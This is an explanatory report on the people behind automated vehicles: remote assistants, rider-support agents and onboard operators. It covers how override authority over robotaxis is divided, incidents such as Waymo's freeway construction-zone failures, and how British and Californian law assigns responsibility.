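# Human operators between automated vehicles and their passengers: oversight, override and what passengers are told

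## The people between an automated vehicle and its passengers

Robotaxis, automated shuttles and automated buses drive themselves, usually within one mapped city or along a fixed route. Many carry no driver or other staff, but every service still depends on people. Some help the vehicle when it stops and cannot find a way forward, others answer passengers who press the help button, and on many services an employee rides along to watch the road. A taxi driver does all of this alone, whereas an automated service divides the work among several people, who may be in different buildings or on different continents and who each know only part of what is happening.

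### What the vehicle does by itself

The hardware and software that drive the vehicle make up its automated driving system (ADS). The term comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, whose standard J3016 sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 and reserves "ADS" for Level 3 and above. A Level 3 system may still need a person in the vehicle to take over. If something fails, a Level 4 system must bring the vehicle to a safe stop without human help, provided that it has stayed within its operational design domain, meaning the streets, speeds and weather for which its developers designed it. Driverless robotaxis work at Level 4.

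SAE's definition of driving covers steering, braking, accelerating, detecting and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with its lights, horn and signals. It excludes choosing the destination and route, so an employee can send a robotaxi home by another road without driving it under that definition.

When the automated driving system cannot or should not continue, it brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss et al., 2025) describes this as a stable, stationary state that minimises crash risk. The definition covers only crashes, so a shuttle stopped on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on can meet it regardless of what is happening to the people inside.

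### Four jobs

The remote assistant works at a desk in a control centre and gives the ADS information or advice while the ADS keeps driving. The assistant has to make sense of video from the vehicle, vehicle data and a map quickly, one vehicle at a time. The assistant communicates mostly with the ADS, responding to its requests by picking an answer or drawing a path. At Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, assistants only respond to requests and do not watch vehicles continuously, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). They work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, as Colorado Politics reported in *What happens when robotaxis meet motorcades in DC?* (2026). One group of these assistants, the US-based Event Response Team, also coordinates with emergency services and handles what follows a collision.

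A remote driver also sits outside the vehicle but controls its motion directly, and so has to watch the road through the cameras throughout the drive. Nearly all US companies say they do not use remote drivers. Tesla is an exception, and told the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey that its remote staff can take over a vehicle and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, according to the office's survey of seven companies, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo told Markey that its remote staff had never moved a robotaxi in US on-road operations, though in rare circumstances they could move a stopped one, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

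The rider-support agent speaks to passengers through the vehicle or the app and may have no power over the vehicle. Waymo has long kept this job separate from remote assistance. Its application to test driverless vehicles in California, an older document, listed separate training outlines for "fleet response specialists", who help the vehicle, and for rider support agents. More recently, Waymo (2026) has offered parents "specially-trained Rider Support agents" for teenagers who hold their own accounts. Little else about the role is public. An agent needs at least a voice line and the details of the trip. The operating company decides whether the agent can also see the cabin or the ADS's reason for stopping. Without that reason, the agent cannot tell passengers why the vehicle has stopped, which is what most of them will ask.

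The onboard operator rides in the vehicle, often behind the wheel, and can see the road directly and talk to passengers face to face. Waymo was still testing in Philadelphia in October 2026, and its specialists there kept their hands off the wheel but had to be ready to grab it and pull over, PhillyVoice reported in *After testing in Philly for more than a year, Waymo won't offer* (2026). Motional, another robotaxi developer, has remote assistants but also typically runs its vehicles with a person on board, according to Senator Markey's office.

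Wolf and colleagues add two more roles. A fleet manager watches the whole fleet, dispatches vehicles and takes emergency calls, and a field operator drives out to any vehicle that nobody can help remotely. In a small service, one person might hold several of these jobs. Wolf and colleagues cite a warning against combining too many, since someone absorbed in one vehicle's problem cannot keep an overview of the rest.

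### Where assistance ends and driving begins

SAE J3016 defines remote assistance as a person at a distance giving "information or advice" to a vehicle in driverless operation when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. It defines remote driving as performing part or all of the driving task from a distance in real time. Some cases are hard to classify, such as when a person draws a line around an obstacle on a screen and the vehicle follows it, which could be seen as either advice or remote driving.

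A group from German research institutes and industry has proposed a way to decide. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road Traffic*, divide the driving software into three stages:

- Sense, which builds a picture of the surroundings from the sensors
- Plan, which selects a behaviour, a path and a speed
- Act, which turns the plan into commands for steering, throttle and brake

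Their criterion is the stage at which the vehicle processes the human's input. Input that enters only at Sense or Plan is remote assistance, with the ADS still driving, while input that goes straight to Act is remote driving. The line on the screen therefore counts as assistance, as long as the ADS uses it in its own planning and can still check it, replan or override it.

The equipment a remote operator uses does not determine whether they are driving a vehicle or assisting it. Shi and colleagues imagine a vehicle that has stopped for what may be only a shadow. An operator in the control centre, who has a steering wheel and pedals, steers as if to drive over it. If the vehicle's software only infers from this that the operator considers the object harmless, and then drives on itself, the operator has assisted the vehicle.

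A developer can apply this test by tracing where each input goes, but an inspector in the control room cannot apply it without seeing the software design. The human's contribution can also be large even when it is called "assistance". Shi and colleagues point out that an assistant who declares an area drivable may lead the ADS to disregard an object it has already detected. If that takes the vehicle outside its operational design domain, the ADS can no longer avoid collisions reliably, and the assistant has to watch continuously. Because of cases like this, people still dispute whether assistants carry safety responsibility. Koopman even argues, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, that all robotaxis have remote drivers.

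Commands to stop do not fit clearly under either definition. Wolf and colleagues put them in a separate category, remote intervention, along with releasing a vehicle to start and sounding its horn. In remote intervention, the person overrides the ADS but does not drive. Shi and colleagues use "remote assistance" more broadly than SAE does, to include a person deactivating a defective vehicle without waiting for a request. People therefore cannot reliably tell from the job title "remote assistant" whether its holder can stop the vehicle, so an operating company has to specify this separately.

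### One trip past a fallen tree

Suppose a passenger is riding in a driverless robotaxi when a fallen tree blocks the lane. The only way around it is across a lane divider, which the developers have programmed the ADS not to cross, so the vehicle stops. Motional's *Smart Choices*, the company's own account of how it handles such situations, describes the remote assistant stepping in when a vehicle stops and does not start moving again.

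Several software steps come between the vehicle's sensors and the assistant's screen. The sensors produce a great deal of data, so a program on board encodes it for the network, and another program at the desk decodes it and arranges it for display. Software may also stitch several camera views into one. Shi and colleagues set out these steps to show that either end can modify the information. The picture may leave out a hanging branch. If the screen also shows the ADS's labels for the objects around the vehicle, the assistant may mistake a wrong label for fact. The scene is also slightly out of date when it appears because of latency, the delay in transmission.

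The remote assistant reviews the manoeuvres that the automated driving system (ADS) has generated, or draws a path. Software at the assistant's desk may join a few clicked points into a continuous line, which software in the vehicle converts into a format the ADS can process. Before moving, Motional's vehicles check that the path is still safe, since a pedestrian may have stepped off the kerb in the seconds it took to draw. If the check fails, the vehicle stays put and the search for a way through starts again.

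Such a check is good at catching a path that has become physically dangerous, but it offers less protection against a wrong answer to a factual question. Senator Markey's office cites a US National Transportation Safety Board investigation of a Waymo vehicle that relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign out.

Motional wants all this to take seconds, or a minute in a hard case, so that passengers may not realise that anyone helped. This aim comes from company publicity, with no measurements to support it. If the passenger does notice and presses the help button, the rider-support agent has to explain the stop. The explanation passes from the ADS to a status message or a colleague's note, and then to the agent, who puts it into their own words for the passenger. If "lane blocked, waiting for guidance" has been shortened to "vehicle stopped"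 by the time it reaches the agent's screen, the agent must find the assistant, admit to not knowing the reason, or guess.

Information also has to travel from the passenger to the vehicle. The passenger can see through the side window that a second branch is about to fall across the gap the assistant has chosen. If the passenger reports this, the agent has to recognise that it is more than a complaint about the delay and contact whoever is handling the vehicle. The assistant then has to turn the warning into something the ADS can use, such as a different path or an instruction to wait. The warning can be lost at any of these steps, and the vehicle may move off before it gets through.

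Wolf and colleagues suggest that the fleet manager or a customer-support team take general enquiries and forward anything about driving to the remote operator, their term for both remote assistants and remote drivers. They also want the remote operator to be able to talk directly to passengers while dealing with their vehicle, which would take one person out of the chain of communication. An onboard operator would remove nearly all of that chain, since passengers could point out a problem, such as a branch, in person.

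### How many people, how many vehicles

Waymo has published the clearest staffing figure. As of 17 February 2026, it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time, including the Event Response Team. They supported a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that provided over 400,000 rides and drove more than four million miles a week. About half of the remote assistants work overseas, according to Senator Markey's office.

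Waymo has about 43 vehicles for each remote assistant on duty, though not all 3,000 vehicles are on the road at once. This ratio doesn't show how often the vehicles need help, although Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026) takes it as proof that the system handles the vast majority of situations without human input. Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, so each hour of an assistant's time corresponds to about 340 miles of driving and 34 rides. Nobody could drive 340 miles remotely in an hour, so people in control centres can't be steering the whole fleet. But if every ride needed a minute of help, the assistants would be busy for a little over half their time. The staffing level is therefore compatible with help on nearly every trip or on very few. Only a count of requests for help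 could show how often assistants are needed, and all seven companies that the senator's office asked, including Waymo, declined to give one.

Waymo has grown since February. Earlier in 2026, it announced that it was providing 500,000 paid rides a week, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. Its fleet stood at roughly 4,000 vehicles in October, according to Stumpf (2026) in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, which cites a Semafor report based on unnamed sources. California's regulator has firmer data, but only for that state. Using those data, Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week. None of these reports updates the number of assistants. If 70 were still on duty, each would now cover about 57 vehicles. Waymo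 would need about 93 to maintain the February ratio.

Hubbard also finds that the vehicles carry no passenger for nearly half their miles. An empty vehicle can still get stuck behind a tree and need remote assistance, so a company cannot size its remote-assistance team from passenger numbers alone. It also cannot size its rider-support team from miles driven, since so many of those miles involve no rider.

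The Chinese company Pony.ai runs a fleet of similar size. It had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September 2026, according to wallstreet-online's *75 % mehr Umsatz*, up from the 1,975 given in August in *PONY AI Inc. Reports Second Quarter 2026 Financial Results* (2026). In the August release, its chief technology officer credited better technology with letting its teams support larger fleets, but gave no staffing figure. Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles and have since loosened the rule. This report is second-hand and does not cover Pony.ai's present practice, but at that ratio the September fleet would need more than 900 people on duty. The gap between 900 and 70 may reflect different jobs as much as different technology, because an operator required to watch three vehicles does a different job from an assistant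 who waits for requests.

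## Deciding who may stop, redirect or overrule the vehicle

An operating company must decide what each person may make the vehicle do before it can work out how many people it needs. Override authority is the power to make the vehicle do something other than what the ADS has chosen, including stopping. A driverless service has to divide this authority in writing beforehand, because the people who share it may have only seconds to act.

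### Drawing up the list

Seven decisions cover most of what happens on a trip: starting, stopping, changing the route, passing an obstacle, moving after a crash, unlocking the doors and ending the trip. For each, the company names who may propose it, who decides, and who can veto it. A proposal has no effect until the decider accepts it. A veto can only block an action, so an agent who can veto a start can keep the vehicle parked but cannot make it leave.

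The company must also write down what the vehicle does if the person assigned a decision does not respond, and check that this person has the information needed to make it. The best public evidence on both points is a set of letters to Senator Markey from Aurora (2026), a developer of automated trucks, and six other companies. Motional writes that its remote staff can see through the outside cameras but have no access to cameras or microphones in the cabin. They are therefore well placed to judge whether a lane is clear, but not whether a passenger has finished getting in.

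Some of the seven are easy to assign. A wrong route usually causes only a delay, so a company can let several people change the route. Control of the doors is also easy to assign while the vehicle is stopped, because passengers should not need permission to get out.

Moving after a crash is much harder. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then pulled over with her trapped underneath. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, blames a misdiagnosis of the crash. He says the car alerted the remote centre but started moving without waiting for a reply.

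Waymo told the senator that a collision alert should reach its staff in about 100 milliseconds, but that the ADS pulls over whether or not anyone confirms the collision. Pulling over gets passengers out of traffic after a clipped mirror on a fast road, but if someone is under the car, it could drag them, as happened in San Francisco. Unless a company can show that its vehicles reliably tell these situations apart, it should have a person decide whether the vehicle moves, and keep it still until they do.

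### Advice, approval and direct control

At Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, remote staff advise the ADS. Waymo's assistants do anything from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, and the ADS can use or discard their input. In one of Waymo's videos, a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to ride into that route. Zoox's remote staff can see and hear what the vehicle's sensors pick up, and can see the ADS's planned actions. If they suggest a path, the ADS determines whether and how to follow it.

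This design tolerates delay well, because nobody outside the vehicle has to react in time to prevent a collision. If the connection fails, the vehicle can still find a place to stop. Aurora also defends the design on security grounds, because its trucks accept no remote steering, braking or acceleration, so an intruder on the network cannot drive them. The drawback is that an employee who sees a vehicle doing something dangerous cannot steer or brake it remotely either.

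Motional and May Mobility, which runs driverless vehicles for transit agencies and ride-hailing firms, describe a role for agents that is closer to granting permission. As in the fallen-tree example, Motional's agents approve the vehicle's own plan or replace it, for instance with two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pick-up area. May Mobility's agents suggest or approve choices that could take the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". At both companies the ADS can still reject a manoeuvre at the last moment. May Mobility says its agents cannot override the vehicle, and it is true that they cannot force it to move, but they can veto any manoeuvre that needs their approval.

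A specific plan is easier to judge than an open question, and the record later shows exactly what the agent approved. But an agent who approves good plans all day may approve a bad one without looking closely.

Tesla gives its remote staff the most power. They can nudge a vehicle a short distance forwards or backwards, lock or unlock its doors, restart its systems and change its destination. If none of this works, they can drive it themselves. Tesla says in its letter that they can take over only when the vehicle is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive it at no more than 10. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla says more strictly that direct input begins only from a standstill. The ADS has to grant access, and the software first checks the connection and the health of the vehicle.

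Tesla's reason for allowing remote driving is that staff can quickly move a vehicle out of a bad position, instead of leaving it there until a first responder or a Tesla employee arrives. Remote driving is much more sensitive to latency than giving the vehicle advice is. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, before the remote driver has begun to react, a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 miles per hour and 27 centimetres at 2 miles per hour. Tesla gave the office no latency figures.

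Waymo has built a much more limited tool for a car that has stopped partly in a lane of a fast road. A specially trained member of its Event Response Team can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at fixed angles.

Both tools are for vehicles that have stopped or nearly stopped. A vehicle that is moving fast and doing the wrong thing needs a stop control. An onboard operator with a brake pedal or a stop button has no transmission delay, but the company needs one in every vehicle. A remote stop is cheaper. Motional allows a form of it in limited circumstances, such as at an emergency scene, where its agents may direct a vehicle to stop safely while they assess the situation. A remote stop works only if someone is watching the vehicle or is alerted in time.

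Passengers are there throughout the ride, and they notice many problems first. They also panic, play pranks and press the wrong button, and an abrupt stop in a freeway lane can kill them. Waymo gives passengers a button to request that the car pull over, and the ADS chooses the place. This is a sensible compromise if the ADS has correctly identified the car's location and surroundings. If it has not, the passenger depends on it to choose a stopping place using the same wrong information that caused the problem.

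### What the vehicle can and cannot reject

All seven companies assured the senator's office that the ADS would ignore dangerous advice, but its ability to do so depends on the kind of help it requested. It can check a suggested path against its sensors, as Motional's vehicles do before moving off. If it requested help because it could not identify the colour of a traffic light, it would have little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

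Koopman recounts that in January 2024 a Waymo drove through a red light after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider crossing on green fell and slid, apparently in reaction to the car, but no injuries were reported. The Waymo that passed a stopped school bus in Austin had also acted on a wrong answer.

Waymo told the senator that a request does not necessarily mean the ADS is stuck. It said its vehicles also send requests when they could confidently proceed, and resolve the "vast majority" of requests themselves before an agent replies. If so, most wrong answers would arrive too late to do harm. The dangerous answers would be among those the vehicle waited for, and Waymo treats the figures that would show how many requests made it wait as a trade secret.

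Motional reports that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 were about unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. An ADS can check suggested paths around obstacles better than it can check other advice. As it learns to find those paths alone, a growing share of the remaining requests may be questions whose answers it cannot check. This is only a guess, because Motional does not break down the other 94%.

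The companies' best reply is that collision avoidance stays active whatever the assistant says. An ADS that has wrongly accepted that a light is green should still brake for a lorry crossing in front of it. Zoox makes the same argument about outdated images, saying the vehicle will not act on a tactician's advice if it conflicts with what is really there. This substantial protection is why a wrong answer from an assistant is usually less dangerous than the same mistake by a driver.

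Collision avoidance does not make the answer harmless, though. The moped rider fell even though the robotaxi hit nothing. Traffic rules also keep a margin between vehicles and people who have not yet stepped into the road, and a car that passes a school bus has lost that margin before there is anything to brake for. Collision avoidance also sometimes fails. Koopman cites a Cruise vehicle that hit a city bus its lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) had detected, and a Waymo that hit a utility pole because of a software defect.

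The check is also not independent if the advice can make the ADS disregard an object, a risk that Shi and colleagues pointed out. Anyone assessing a service should therefore ask whether any human input can change what the collision-avoidance software treats as an obstacle.

An operating company can sort its vehicles' requests for remote assistance by type, feed the automated driving system (ADS) wrong answers in simulation, and count how many the ADS rejects for each type. Waymo says it checks with every software release that its ADS rejects unsafe paths, but it gives no results. If the ADS accepts most wrong answers to a type of request, the remote assistant is making the decision. A second person could then confirm any answer that sends the vehicle past a red light or a school bus, though this would add a few seconds' wait.

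### Koopman's six roles

The industry distinguishes driving from all other tasks. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, a group of companies, states in its guidance that remote assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions" such as the driving task. Koopman takes the companies to mean that people who do not steer have no responsibility for safety.

The letters are worded somewhat more carefully. Zoox, for instance, writes that its tacticians are not responsible for "driving behavior and controls". The companies' precautions also suggest that agents' mistakes could hurt someone. Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining before the agent returns to live work.

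Koopman, in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, replaces the distinction between driver and assistant with six roles, each of which someone can fill on site or remotely:

- The operator continuously controls at least one part of the vehicle's motion, such as the steering.
- The supervisor watches the automation and has to notice trouble and intervene, even if the vehicle does not ask for help.
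- The decider answers a particular question or approves a particular plan when the automation asks.
- The responder deals with incidents that the automation cannot handle, including crashes, stuck vehicles and passengers' problems.
- The person on standby waits, alert enough to take up another role in time.
- The maintainer charges, cleans, inspects and repairs the vehicles, and diagnoses faults.

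He argues that a decider whose answer can change what the vehicle does has a part in the outcome and owes reasonable care, and that there was no point in asking if no answer could change anything. He also says that assistants take part in the driving task, since recognising a traffic signal or a school bus is part of driving.

Waymo's account of requests that resolve themselves weakens the second half of the dilemma, because it can make sense to ask for an opinion that may not be needed. The first half still holds, and it shows that a decider's work affects safety, but not that deciders are drivers. Koopman himself says in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?* that he does not expect to find overseas staff steering robotaxis through US cities. Who should be legally liable when a decider gets it wrong is a separate question.

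Each role in Koopman's scheme needs different powers. A decider needs a clear question and enough time to answer it. If the vehicle requests instructions on what to do next, rather than permission to pass something, Koopman counts the person as a responder, who may have to call the police or send a crew. A supervisor needs to be able to stop the vehicle without waiting for a request from it. Waymo's assistants respond only to requests, so a Waymo with no employee on board has no supervisor in Koopman's sense.

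### Two rides that nobody could stop

In December 2024 a Waymo taking a man to the airport kept circling a car park in Scottsdale, Arizona. He filmed his call with the rider-support agent, who told him that she could not control the car and asked him to open the app. Accounts differ on how the incident ended. Some news reports said the agent eventually got the car under control. Waymo said that the loop delayed the trip by just over five minutes, that the car then took him to his destination, and that a software update had since fixed the fault.

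If the news reports are right, Waymo had some way to end the loop, but the agent took several minutes to find or reach it. If the car instead recovered by itself, the agent could only talk to the passenger. Koopman includes open-ended help for passengers in a responder's job, but this responder apparently had little more than a voice line.

The second, much more dangerous ride was in May 2026, when Elliot Slade and his fiancée took a Waymo from San Mateo to their home in San Francisco. Johns (2026) reported for the television station ABC7, in *Trapped in a haywire Waymo*, that the car tried to merge on Highway 101 as lanes closed for roadworks, then drove through the cones and sped up. A highway patrol car chased it, and someone shouted at the Waymo to stop.

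CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo* quotes Slade on trying to get help: "No one was picking up." He said the car accelerated for roughly 20 seconds and put its speed at 70 miles per hour. At that speed it would have covered more than 600 metres in that time. A Waymo representative came on the line only after the car had left the highway by itself and pulled over on a residential street. She said it had looked like a stressful experience and asked whether they wanted to continue. Neither outlet reports whether the couple pressed the button to pull over.

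According to SFist (2026), a second video that Slade posted shows a remote operator taking over the car before it entered the works. Nobody has confirmed this, and Waymo says it has no remote drivers. An assistant answering a request during the confused merge would fit both claims, but there is no public evidence that this happened.

Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, when it recalled the software of 3,871 vehicles. The cars had failed to recognise freeway construction zones, or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Seven of them drove into live roadworks in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, the day before Slade posted his video, so his car was probably one of them. Six had made similar mistakes in Phoenix in April.

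An ADS that does not detect a construction zone will not request help with it. Oversight in which people only answer requests therefore fails when the ADS is confidently wrong. Waymo seems to partly accept this, since its remedy includes, besides new software, operational changes that "enable more Remote Assistance capability" once a vehicle has entered a freeway construction zone. Waymo does not specify what its staff can now do, or whether they can do it without a request from the vehicle.

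Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and the problem came back. Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, reports that three of its cars drove into a closed section of Highway 101 on 5 November, and that another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280 the next day. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported that the bar stays until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. None of this coverage describes a remote assistant stepping in.

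On Interstate 280, highway patrol officers stopped a driverless Waymo by blocking its path with their own vehicles. The highway patrol had not communicated with Waymo about the incident when Police1 published *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. Police can lawfully order any vehicle to stop, but when nobody is at the wheel, either the automated driving system must recognize the order or the company must relay it.

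California has begun to write the second route into its rules. Companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can electronically order a fleet to clear an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Vehicles already inside must leave and no more may enter, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Such an order suits a fire or a street closure. But two minutes is far too long when a car is speeding towards road workers, so someone at the company needs the power to stop it at once.

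### A priority rule from aviation

Once several parties can give a vehicle instructions, those instructions will sometimes conflict. In aviation, such a conflict led to a collision on 1 July 2002 between a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo plane over Überlingen in southern Germany, which killed all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which communicates with the system in the other aircraft so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. A controller in Zurich had just told the Russian crew to descend when their TCAS told them to climb. They followed the controller while the cargo crew followed their TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

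The procedures of the time were not clear enough about which instruction took priority, so the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, revised them. Pilots now follow a TCAS instruction even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They tell the controller as soon as they can, and the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

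Much of the reasoning carries over to robotaxis. In the last seconds before a collision, the onboard system has the more recent information. A remote assistant at Waymo sees a picture typically 150 to 250 milliseconds old and takes seconds to answer. If the assistant says "go" and the ADS brakes for a pedestrian, the braking should take precedence, and the assistant should not send another command to move until the vehicle reports that the way is clear.

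But TCAS has priority only when it gives an instruction. Otherwise, pilots keep following the controller. The robotaxi companies' designs go further, since in most of them the ADS also prevails when a person has detected a problem and it has not. On Highway 101 the ADS had either missed the construction zone or ranked it too low, so giving it priority would have prevented a person from correcting the error. The part of the aviation rule worth copying is the narrower principle that whichever of the two detects a hazard, the ADS or the person, can overrule the other's decision to proceed.

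A car standing in a fast lane or on a level crossing is in danger. A remote order to stop should therefore make the vehicle slow down immediately, but let the automated driving system choose the stopping place within a fixed time. Pilots can refuse an instruction that would endanger the aircraft. A driverless car has nobody aboard to do this, so the developer has to program the software to refuse dangerous instructions and test that it does.

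### An authority table for one service

The table below is for an invented robotaxi service in a Californian city, with driverless cars that also use freeways. The service has rider-support agents, remote assistants and a small team of incident responders. Waymo has not published its full division of authority. In *Advice Letter 0004*, Waymo asked the California Public Utilities Commission to approve an updated Passenger Safety Plan. Such a plan would be a natural place for this kind of table.

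The main difference from the designs above is that a rider-support agent can order a stop. The Scottsdale agent needed that power, and ordering a stop requires no driving skill as long as the ADS picks the place. It creates a new risk that a mistaken or malicious agent could stop cars that are driving well, so each agent can stop only the car whose passenger is on the line. Incident responders can stop any car without waiting for a request, but it takes two of them to stop many cars at once.

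| Decision | Who proposes | Who decides | Who can veto | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the trip | Passenger | ADS, once the doors are shut and the way is clear | Rider-support agent, incident responder | The car stays parked |
| Stop at the next safe place | Passenger, police | Passenger, rider-support agent or incident responder; any one is enough | Nobody; the ADS chooses only the place, within a fixed time | The passenger's button works without staff |
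| Brake to avoid a collision | ADS | ADS | Nobody | The ADS brakes without asking |
| Change the route | Passenger, ADS, rider-support agent | ADS, among open roads | Incident responder, emergency officials | The car keeps to its route, or stops if the road is closed |
| Pass an obstacle by breaking a normal traffic rule | ADS or remote assistant | Remote assistant | ADS, if it detects a hazard; incident responder | The car waits, and a field crew sets out after a fixed time |
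| Proceed on an answer the ADS cannot check, such as the colour of a light | ADS | Two remote assistants, who must agree | Either assistant; the ADS, if it detects a hazard | The car stays stopped, and an incident responder takes over |
| Move after a crash | ADS, police | Incident responder, after checking the cameras and the recording of the impact | ADS, police, paramedics | The car stays still with its hazard lights on, and staff call the emergency services |
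| Unlock the doors | Passenger, rider-support agent | Passenger, once the car has stopped | ADS, only while the car is moving | The inside handle works without power or a connection |
| End the trip early | Passenger, rider-support agent | Passenger; incident responder if the car is unsafe | Nobody; the ADS chooses only the place | The car stops at the next safe place |
| Leave or avoid an emergency area | Emergency officials | Emergency officials | Nobody; the ADS still avoids collisions on the way | An incident responder calls the officials and sends a field crew |

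## Matching legal responsibility to authority

An authority table records who may act, but legislators and courts decide who is legally responsible for the result. They wrote most of their rules for a driver at the wheel. Britain and Germany have passed statutes that assign that driver's legal role to companies, and Germany also places duties on a human supervisor outside the vehicle. California regulates the company and leaves much of the rest to general law. An operating company needs to know these rules before it draws up its table, because some require it to give a particular person a particular power.

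### Four kinds of responsibility

A single wrong answer from a remote assistant can lead to four kinds of proceedings:

- In criminal law, a prosecutor has to prove that a person or company committed an offence, and a court can impose a fine or prison.
- In civil law, the injured person claims compensation, usually from an insurer or from whoever was careless.
- A regulator can fine the company, restrict its service or stop it, even if nobody suffered an injury.
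- An employer can retrain, discipline or dismiss the employee, under a contract that the public never sees.

Discipline and liability for compensation often fall on different people. Waymo withdraws an assistant's certification after a mistake, whether or not a court would call the mistake negligent. But an injured passenger has little reason to sue an assistant who could not pay. In *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*, Susanna Gallun, a lawyer who studies transport policy at the University of Texas at Austin, tells Yoshida that the traditional route is respondeat superior ("let the master answer"), a doctrine under which the employer pays for harm that an employee negligently causes at work.

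Outsourcing makes that route longer. Yoshida lists four possible defendants if a Waymo assistant's advice causes a crash: the driving software, Waymo, the assistant, and any outside firm that runs the remote assistance. Nobody can sue software, and Waymo and the outside firm each have a reason to blame the other.

### Britain: two companies in place of a driver

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* divides the driver's responsibility between two bodies. The authorised self-driving entity, in practice the developer or manufacturer, has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle keeps driving safely and legally. The licensed no-user-in-charge operator, which for a robotaxi is the operating company, has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on journeys where nobody in the vehicle is in charge. One firm can be both, and in *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act*, the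 law firm Taylor Wessing expects the operator typically to be the manufacturer.

Neither body existed on 12 June 2026, because ministers had not brought into force the parts of the act that create them. Commencement orders made since then may have changed this. The permit scheme for automated passenger services had already started, on 15 May 2026. A permit exempts a company from taxi, private-hire and bus licensing for the areas and vehicles named in the permit. If the service resembles a taxi, every local licensing authority in the area must consent, though an authority that does not reply within six weeks counts as consenting. Permits last at most five years, and safety drivers must hold a taxi or private-hire licence during the pilot period, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services* (2026).

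A permit does not certify that a vehicle can drive itself or exempt anyone from ordinary driving offences. Minor breaches of its conditions are also hard to punish proportionately. Lightwood (2026), in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, promised Parliament independent assessment, monitoring and enforcement, but ministers had not brought into force the civil sanctions for breaking a permit's conditions. The Department for Transport planned for regulators to vary, suspend or withdraw permits, but suspension is a heavy response to a breach such as answering passengers' calls too slowly.

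Once the rest of the act applies, a vehicle will commit a "traffic infraction" if, while driving itself, it does something that would have been an offence with a person in control. Nobody has to prove what that hypothetical person was thinking, so a robotaxi that passes a red light commits an infraction whatever the reason. The minister can then order the self-driving entity to change its practice, compensate road users or pay a penalty. The entity avoids these orders only if the operator's failure to meet a requirement of the licensing regulations "wholly caused" the infraction.

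That exception fits remote assistance badly. If an assistant tells the ADS that a red light is green and the ADS accepts the answer, the ADS's design is part of the cause, so the self-driving entity probably cannot use the exception. It also cannot use the exception if the operator trained and staffed its control centre as required and the assistant made a mistake, because the operator has then breached no requirement. The minister could act against the self-driving entity but might have no ground for acting against the operator. Ministers could close this gap when they write the licensing regulations by setting a standard for assistants' answers as well as for their training.

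The act barely mentions remote assistants. It generally protects the user-in-charge, a person in the vehicle who could take the controls, from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives itself. Nobody outside the vehicle has that immunity, so a remote assistant would have to argue that answering a question is not driving. The act's definitions support that argument, since they define "control" as control of the vehicle's motion.

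The act also creates a difficulty for companies that want someone to watch continuously. A vehicle is not travelling autonomously under the act if an individual monitors it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". A company that adds a remote supervisor for safety could therefore find that its vehicle no longer meets the test for self-driving. Employing someone who can order a stop but does not watch each vehicle seems to be allowed, though nobody has tested where the limit is.

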